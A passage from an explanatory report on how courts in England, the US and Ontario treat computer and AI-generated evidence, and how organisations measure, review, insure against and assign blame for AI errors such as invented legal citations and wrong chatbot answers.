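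On 10 March she proposed a more practical version, which would have abolished the presumption but still allowed most computer evidence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a court could have admitted such evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if it was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. This largely answers the worry about delay, because few defendants would dispute the time on a text message. However, a judge who trusted computers could still have dismissed a challenge like the branch managers' as unreasonable.

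Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the branch managers, cited a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, on how other countries handle digital evidence. France requires proof that the evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He said that criminal courts in those countries still functioned. This is only modest evidence that a strict rule can work, because those courts may apply their rules as leniently as English courts applied section 69.

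Several peers expected the minister to deal with the problem through court procedure instead of legislation. Arbuthnot said a meeting with Levitt had given him the impression that she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. He complained that this left the presumption in place and asked whether the civil courts would get similar rules. Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how people could contest a computer error without access to the system. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, saying that much would depend on the details of the rules and of guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service.

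The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next changes to the procedure rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), are dated 29 June. They cover matters such as support for witnesses and the recording of domestic abuse, but leave unchanged the parts on expert evidence and hearsay, where a rule on computer evidence would fit most naturally. In September, 17 months after the call for evidence closed, the Ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The presumption therefore appears to remain in force.

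### Working correctly and still wrong

The Post Office's Horizon system had faults that an expert could find and a programmer could fix. The legal presumption that a computer was working properly is even less suitable for probabilistic systems, which can be wrong when nothing has malfunctioned. Lawal and colleagues report that British police forces use face recognition, risk prediction and language models. As of April 2025, they knew of no British case in which anyone had questioned the reliability of one of these systems in court.

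Suppose the police use a camera that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. If 100,000 people walk past and only one is wanted, the camera will flag about ten innocent people and, at best, one wanted person. It is right about 99.99% of the people it scans, but about ten of its eleven alerts are wrong. A high share of false alerts therefore doesn't show that a camera is broken. Elkington cites a similar share of false matches from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that almost 90% of the matches from the police's live face recognition were false, and counted 2,975 people wrongly identified by 2023. Newer systems may do better.

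To rebut the presumption, a defendant would have to show that the system may not have been working correctly. If "working correctly" means performing as designed, the defendant can't show this, because the system did perform as designed. If it means giving the right answer, any defendant could rebut the presumption by pointing to the known error rate. Either way, the presumption doesn't help the court decide how much weight to give the match. To decide that, the court needs to know how often the system is wrong in similar cases and what other evidence there is against the defendant.

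The argument that disclosure would be enough is weaker for facial recognition than for Horizon. Fujitsu could have handed over a list of known Horizon errors, but when a facial recognition system mistakes one face for another, there may be no record of the mistake, because the system treats it as an ordinary match. The police can disclose how the system performed in tests only if someone has tested it. A duty to disclose would not require anyone to run those tests, but a prosecutor who had to show that the evidence was reliable would need the results.

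Lawal and colleagues propose matching the level of scrutiny to the type of technology. They distinguish regulated devices that follow fixed rules, semi-automated technologies, and complex probabilistic systems, which would face the most scrutiny. Manufacturers and police would have to supply error reports, update records and logs, and tell the court about any remote access. Independent auditors would check the complex systems, and courts could hold hearings on reliability before trial. Police would also have to declare when they had used generative AI to write a witness statement or crime report.

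A simple device can be wrong, as Horizon was, though it was accounting software with no machine learning. A scheme that assumed rule-based systems were safe would repeat the Law Commission's mistake, so it matters that Lawal and colleagues reserve their lightest treatment for simple devices that are also regulated. They would consider whether a device is independently regulated and routinely checked.

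One proposal would require prosecutors to prove beyond reasonable doubt that software-generated evidence is reliable. This may be too strict. Courts hear eyewitnesses who could be mistaken, and a software match that is right only 80% of the time can still be useful alongside other evidence. It would be more sensible to make prosecutors prove the error rate and let the jury consider the match with that in mind.

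Lawal and colleagues describe an Ohio judge who compared a face-recognition match to a tip from an anonymous informant. Cleveland police had used the match to get a warrant to search a murder suspect's home, where they found what they believed was the weapon. Such a tip can be a good reason to investigate someone, but it is not enough on its own to justify a search, so the judge excluded the weapon from evidence.

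### Should AI evidence meet the standard for experts?

In American federal courts, an expert witness who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. But non-experts can also present AI output. For example, according to Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

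A committee that advises the federal judiciary on evidence proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the standards for expert testimony to some machine output offered without an expert. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the text that the committee published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have covered "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, but not the output of "simple scientific instruments."

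Critics mostly attacked the wording. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) objected that the committee had meant to address machine learning but had written a far broader rule. A commentator in Above the Law, a legal news site, pointed out that calculators and spreadsheets are machines too, and asked what counted as a simple scientific instrument. Others thought there was no problem to solve yet. But Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that litigators warned judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value, which would be expected if people trust machines by default.

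Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that members rewrote the published version in May. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

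The draft suits probabilistic systems better than the English presumption does, because it treats reliability as something to measure. Under the draft, a court should usually exclude the evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But an expert could overcome this objection by describing how developers trained the system and showing through tests that it rarely errs. In its explanatory note, the committee also tells courts to consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case. This matters when reliability is uneven, since a system that recognises faces well in passport photographs may do badly with blurred security footage.

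The same note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". This warning is almost the opposite of the English presumption. Even after a court admits the evidence, the defence cannot cross-examine an AI system as it could a human expert, and the warning would address that problem too.

Bellin thinks AI output should instead count as hearsay. Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, and he would extend this to what an AI system "told" them. Some AI statements would still be admissible, because the hearsay rules have ways to separate evidence courts should hear from evidence they should not. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules fit AI output, since the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and an AI system can't be cross-examined. Bellin's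 approach would at least stop the police officer from simply repeating ChatGPT's conclusion.

The committee decided to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting before asking for public comment on the new draft. By then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* had reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Ontario's draft rules

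Ontario's proposals for civil cases give judges more discretion. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* on 3 November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had sent a heavily amended draft to the attorney general and expected to have revised text that month. Ontario had already addressed a narrower problem in August, when it began requiring parties to certify that their quotations were accurate, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 275/26)* (2026).

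Under the draft, when a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court may ask for the system's name, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and evidence that the system is valid and reliable. If a court finds that a party has used AI-generated material, such as a faked video, without disclosing it, the court will presume that the material is inadmissible. Under the American committee's more cautious working draft on deepfakes, the party alleging a fake would have to produce evidence of fabrication before the other side had to show that the item was probably authentic.

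The wording of a prompt can change an AI system's answer. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the Ontario committee, gives the example of asking a system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The two prompts would produce materially different results. A speedometer doesn't have this problem because its reading doesn't depend on how someone words a question. A court that knew the AI system's general error rate could still be misled by an output if it hadn't seen the prompt.

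Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft doesn't give the other side a right to see them. Lauwers says a party may keep its prompts private, but the judge may then refuse to admit the evidence. Secrecy can therefore hurt the party relying on the machine, whereas the presumption let the Post Office benefit from records that defendants couldn't see. The draft's weakness is that a judge "may" ask for evidence of reliability but doesn't have to, and a judge who trusts machines by default may not think to ask.

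The table shows how the English rules and the two North American drafts would apply to a false shortfall and a wrong face match. Ontario's draft covers only civil cases, so its row is based on a lawsuit rather than a prosecution.

| Rule | False shortfall from accounting software | Wrong match from a face-recognition system |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, as courts applied it | Admissible if a witness shows that the computer was working | The same |
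| English presumption | Admissible unless there is evidence of a fault | Admissible, and there may be no fault to find |
| March 2026 Lords amendment | If reasonably challenged, admissible only if the court is satisfied that it is reliable | The same |
| Rule 707, May 2026 draft | Probably not covered | Normally needs an expert to show that the system is reliable |
| Ontario's draft | Not covered unless AI produced it | Judge may ask for evidence of reliability |

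Probably neither North American draft would cover another case like Horizon. Limiting Rule 707 to AI answered the complaint about calculators, but it also left out ordinary software too complicated for a defendant to check. American courts would still have Rule 901(b)(9), under which a party can authenticate a computer record by showing that the process produces an accurate result, but Furman notes that this threshold is significantly lower than the one for expert evidence. The March amendment in the Lords would have covered errors by both AI and ordinary software, because it depended on whether someone had reasonably challenged the evidence, not on what kind of machine had produced it.

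## How organisations limit errors and decide who answers for them

Courts usually deal with a machine's error after someone complains, but an organisation that uses an AI system every day has to decide beforehand how many errors it will accept, who will look for them and who will be responsible for those that get through. It can treat every error as a breach of duty by a person who should have caught it, or it can set a tolerable error rate, measure the actual rate and act when that rate exceeds the limit.

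A language model can give a wrong answer without anyone having made a mistake, unless it was someone's job to check that answer. People who are used to deterministic tools easily assume that every error is somebody's fault, because a wrong total in a spreadsheet usually means that someone typed the wrong formula.

### The duty to read what you cite

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a language model can invent one, complete with a court, a date and a page number. A single fake case can be enough for a penalty. In March 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (Bush, 2026). It also ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs. The judges held that no court filing should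 contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

The judges had asked the lawyers whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked their citations. The lawyers called the order void and did not answer. LawNext (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the fake citations. It didn't need to, because the duty to check a citation is the same wherever it comes from. The Nebraska Supreme Court took the same position on 4 December, when it referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel over two fictitious cases. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain how the cases got there.

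A strict duty makes most sense when the person who has it can easily check the work. A lawyer who needs five minutes to open each case and confirm what it says can check a brief that cites 30 cases in two and a half hours. If the lawyer skips this, the opposing lawyers and the judge's staff may each have to do it instead, as the court did in *Whiting*.

The judges gave the lawyers no credit for the cases in the *Whiting* briefs that were real and supported legitimate points. A fake case is evidence about the lawyer as well as the software, so this need not be all-or-none thinking. Anyone who had tried to open the fake case would have found that it did not exist, so the lawyer probably hadn't read some of the other cases either. The fakes may also be concentrated in the weakest arguments, because AI is more likely to invent a case when few or no real ones support the point, according to an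 earlier ruling the judges quoted.

Penalties have to be large enough to make checking worthwhile. If the two and a half hours are worth $750, a lawyer who cares only about money will check only if skipping the check carries more than a 25% risk of a $3,000 fine. For a $15,000 fine, the threshold falls to 5%. The *Whiting* judges chose the higher figure partly because smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate".

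Lawyers can also lose their right to practise. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who cited four invented cases. When a federal court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely in November, though also for neglecting clients and other misconduct.

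### How many invented citations courts have found

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't consider the total very high.

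Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database had 2,184 cases on 10 October. It therefore grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters.

Not all of these 2,334 cases ended with a lawyer being punished. Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases had a recorded professional sanction. Among the lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000, including awards of legal fees. Several courts wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the error sooner, so penalties depend partly on what people do after the error is discovered.

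The database also doesn't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, so the database leaves out other fake citations, including any that judges didn't notice.

### A company answers for its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer to book a flight that day and a return flight five days later. Air Canada then refused the refund.

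In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Like the tenant with the lease summary, Moffatt had no way to know which part of the website was wrong, and the tribunal member saw no reason why customers should have to check one part against another.

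Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, so the decision does not make every wrong answer a breach. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision mentions no evidence of testing. A company that could show a low and closely monitored error rate might have a better defence. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release. If it was an older program with fixed replies, it may have given every bereaved customer the same wrong answer.

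Consultancies have had to answer for AI-assisted work too. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the federal employment department about the computer system that automates welfare penalties. Paoli (2025) reports that the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and took responsibility for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes".

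The department said that the substance of the report still stood. That may be true, but an invented source is a reason to recheck any finding that relied on it. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how, a year later, Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte over an AI-aided report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums. Refunds and apologies give clients some compensation, but clients can't know how many errors Deloitte's reviewers now catch unless someone measures it.

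### Forty-three minutes of failure

Engineers who run large online services have long planned for failures instead of forbidding them. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, explains how they do this with an error budget. A team first sets a target, such as having the service work 99.9% of the time. The service may then fail for the remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

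The team can use up this budget by releasing new features, which often cause failures. If a faulty update takes the service down for 30 minutes in the second week, 13 minutes remain for the rest of the month. Once the budget runs out, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service meets its target again.

Google's engineers argue that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost any service. Each further improvement tends to cost more than the last, while users eventually stop noticing because their own phones and internet connections fail more often. Agreeing on an error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed, also settles in advance a common dispute between developers who want to release features and operators who want to keep the service stable. Both can see how much of the budget is left. Engineers have less reason to hide a mistake if their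 managers expected some mistakes and planned for them.

The case for an error budget is even stronger when a system will always make some errors. An organisation that forbids all errors must either give up the system or keep breaking its own rule. Staff who see managers ignore the rule may stop reporting errors that matter. With a budget, managers have to say how many errors they will accept before they know whom those errors will harm.

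### Why wrong answers are harder to count than downtime

Suppose a town council's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, and the council sets an error budget of 1%, or 100 wrong answers. Someone who knows the right answers has to count the wrong ones. A monitoring program that detects within seconds when a website is down would miss them, because it checks whether pages load, and wrong answers load normally.

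The council could have experts grade a random sample of 300 answers each month. They will find three errors on average if the chatbot is exactly on its error budget, and six if its error rate has doubled. If the council investigates whenever they find six or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 8% of the months when the chatbot is on budget, and miss the problem in nearly half of the months when the error rate has doubled. Larger samples would help, but the council would have to pay for more grading.

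The graders also make mistakes. If they catch every wrong answer but wrongly mark 1% of the right ones as errors, a chatbot with a 1% error rate will appear to have an error rate of about 2%. The council would then pause improvements to its service to fix reported errors, about half of which were correct answers.

Wrong answers vary more in the harm they cause than minutes of downtime do. A wrong opening time may waste someone's afternoon, while a wrong appeal deadline could lose them their home. Wrong answers may also all affect the same people. If 100 of the 10,000 questions are about housing appeals and the chatbot gets every one of them wrong, it is still within its budget. Because AI systems are unevenly reliable, the council would need a separate budget for each important kind of question.

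Organisations that count AI errors have to decide which errors AI caused. Newsroom America reports that Axis Intelligence's incident tracker listed the Nebraska case as an AI failure, although the court had not established that AI was the cause. A strict duty avoids the need to determine whether AI caused an error.

Even errors that are easy to confirm can escape notice. Anyone can check whether a scientific paper exists, yet *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that researchers posted or published 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The estimate comes from an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Checks by journals and by sites that host early versions of papers caught only a fraction of the errors. Misleading summaries of real papers would be much harder to count.

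### Comparing AI with existing practice

To set an error budget, an organisation has to decide how many errors are tolerable. A sensible starting point is the number people make now. Gommers and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women, published in *The Lancet*. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays without AI. In the other group, an AI system rated the risk of cancer, then two radiologists read the X-rays with the highest ratings and one read the rest.

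Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without causing more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. A hospital that insisted on perfection would reject the AI system for missing 19.5% of cancers and keep standard screening, which misses 26.2%.

Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the percentages above, this implies that for every 74 cancers standard screening found and 26 it missed, screening with AI found about 95 and missed about 23. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would never have caused harm, so the trial doesn't establish how many lives the AI would save.

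The averages can also hide new errors. Two radiologists might have caught some of the cancers that the AI-supported group missed, even though that group caught more overall. A woman with one of those cancers could reasonably ask why only one radiologist looked at her X-rays. The hospital could answer that it chose the method that finds more cancers, which is a good answer if it also investigates her case and compensates her for any negligence.

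The comparison with existing practice also helps explain why courts are strict about fake citations. Lawyers working without AI misread cases and miscopy page numbers, but they very rarely invent a case by accident, so a model that invents even one case in a thousand would make filings worse in this respect. A lawyer can also prevent the error by looking up each cited case, whereas looking at an X-ray again will not catch every missed cancer.

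However, an AI system can make fewer errors than existing staff and still make too many. A council whose telephone staff give wrong advice 20% of the time should not be satisfied with a chatbot that is wrong 19% of the time. The council also has to compare the staff and the chatbot on the same questions, because people may still telephone about the hard ones.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

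Many organisations that use an imperfect AI system try to catch its errors by having a person check and approve every output. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that this person may be blamed for the failures of a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Elish, a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal force of an accident, but this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

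Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light indicated only that the plant had sent a signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

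Office reviewers can be in a similar position. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 400 AI-written letters in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If 2% of the letters are wrong, that is eight a day. Catching six of them would be impressive at that speed, since people tend to follow a machine's lead, but the reviewer would still approve two. Over 220 working days, 440 wrong letters would go out under the reviewer's name, which the employer could have predicted when it set the workload.

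Elish's argument is much weaker for a lawyer who chooses to use a chatbot and has time to read the cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had a policy on the use of AI and had given training to over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm. This seems fair, given how much control he had. But if courts routinely spare firms that have a policy, firms may find it cheaper to write one than to give their lawyers time to check.

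Courts can also consider how little control someone had. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached their professional duties over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

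A reviewer's approval means little unless the reviewer has enough time, access to the original documents and the authority to reject the output. The employer should have to answer for errors that the reviewer was bound to miss because of their workload.

### Samples, second readers and incident reports

An employer can test a reviewer by slipping known errors into the work. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, the employer learns that about 40% of such errors get through. The paid testers of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, mostly approved a planted dangerous command. But planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones, so the employer should also have someone thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved work.

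A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different errors. If each misses 40% of errors independently, both miss only 16%. But suppose 20% of errors look so plausible that nobody spots them, and each reader independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each still misses 40%, but now both miss 25%. A second reader with different information, such as the original lease, would help more than one who reads the same fluent summary.

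Two readers can also help estimate how many errors remain, using the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one reader finds 12 errors in a report, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The first reader found 8 of the second reader's 10 errors, which suggests that the first reader catches about 80% of errors. If so, the report contains about 15 errors, because 12 is 80% of 15. The readers have found 14 different errors between them, so about one is left. The estimate is too low when both readers overlook the same kinds of error.

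Sampling can miss rare but serious errors. If one answer in 10,000 could cause serious harm, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. Organisations also need reports from customers and staff. After Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A single complaint can reveal an error that affects many people. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of the error rate, because most people who get a wrong answer don't know it.

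Strict punishment can discourage these reports. American aviation deals with this through a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An organisation using AI could offer its reviewers similar protection while still compensating the people its errors harm. The organisation, which controls the workload and the choice of system, would then answer for errors instead of the reviewers.

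### What insurers and device regulators ask for

An insured company still has to answer for its errors, but its insurer needs to estimate how many there will be and how much harm they will cause. Some insurers have avoided the risk of covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI.

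Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It should expect to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the companies use the same model and a bad update makes them all fail together, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but a $1 billion loss might bankrupt the insurer.

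Others sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. A policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Much like an error budget, the policy sets an agreed standard, and the insurer covers losses when the system falls below it. The company would probably have to pay for errors within the original 5% itself, including small claims like Moffatt's.

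Medical device regulators also accept some errors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices on evidence that they are as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Manufacturers of diagnostic software typically submit test results, such as how many cases of a disease the software catches and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. But the older device may set a low standard, and good test results don't show that patients will be healthier.

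Manufacturers must also report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The agency's rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If software is supposed to catch 90% of cancers, one missed cancer may not count as a malfunction, but an unusual run of misses probably would. The duty to report deaths and serious injuries can apply even when the software performed as designed.

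The FDA has also addressed the problem that updates can shift errors from some cases to others. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can ask it to authorise a plan for future changes to an AI device. The plan has to describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it can't use the plan to release an update that fails its tests. The tests need to cover different groups of patients separately, such as women with dense breast tissue.
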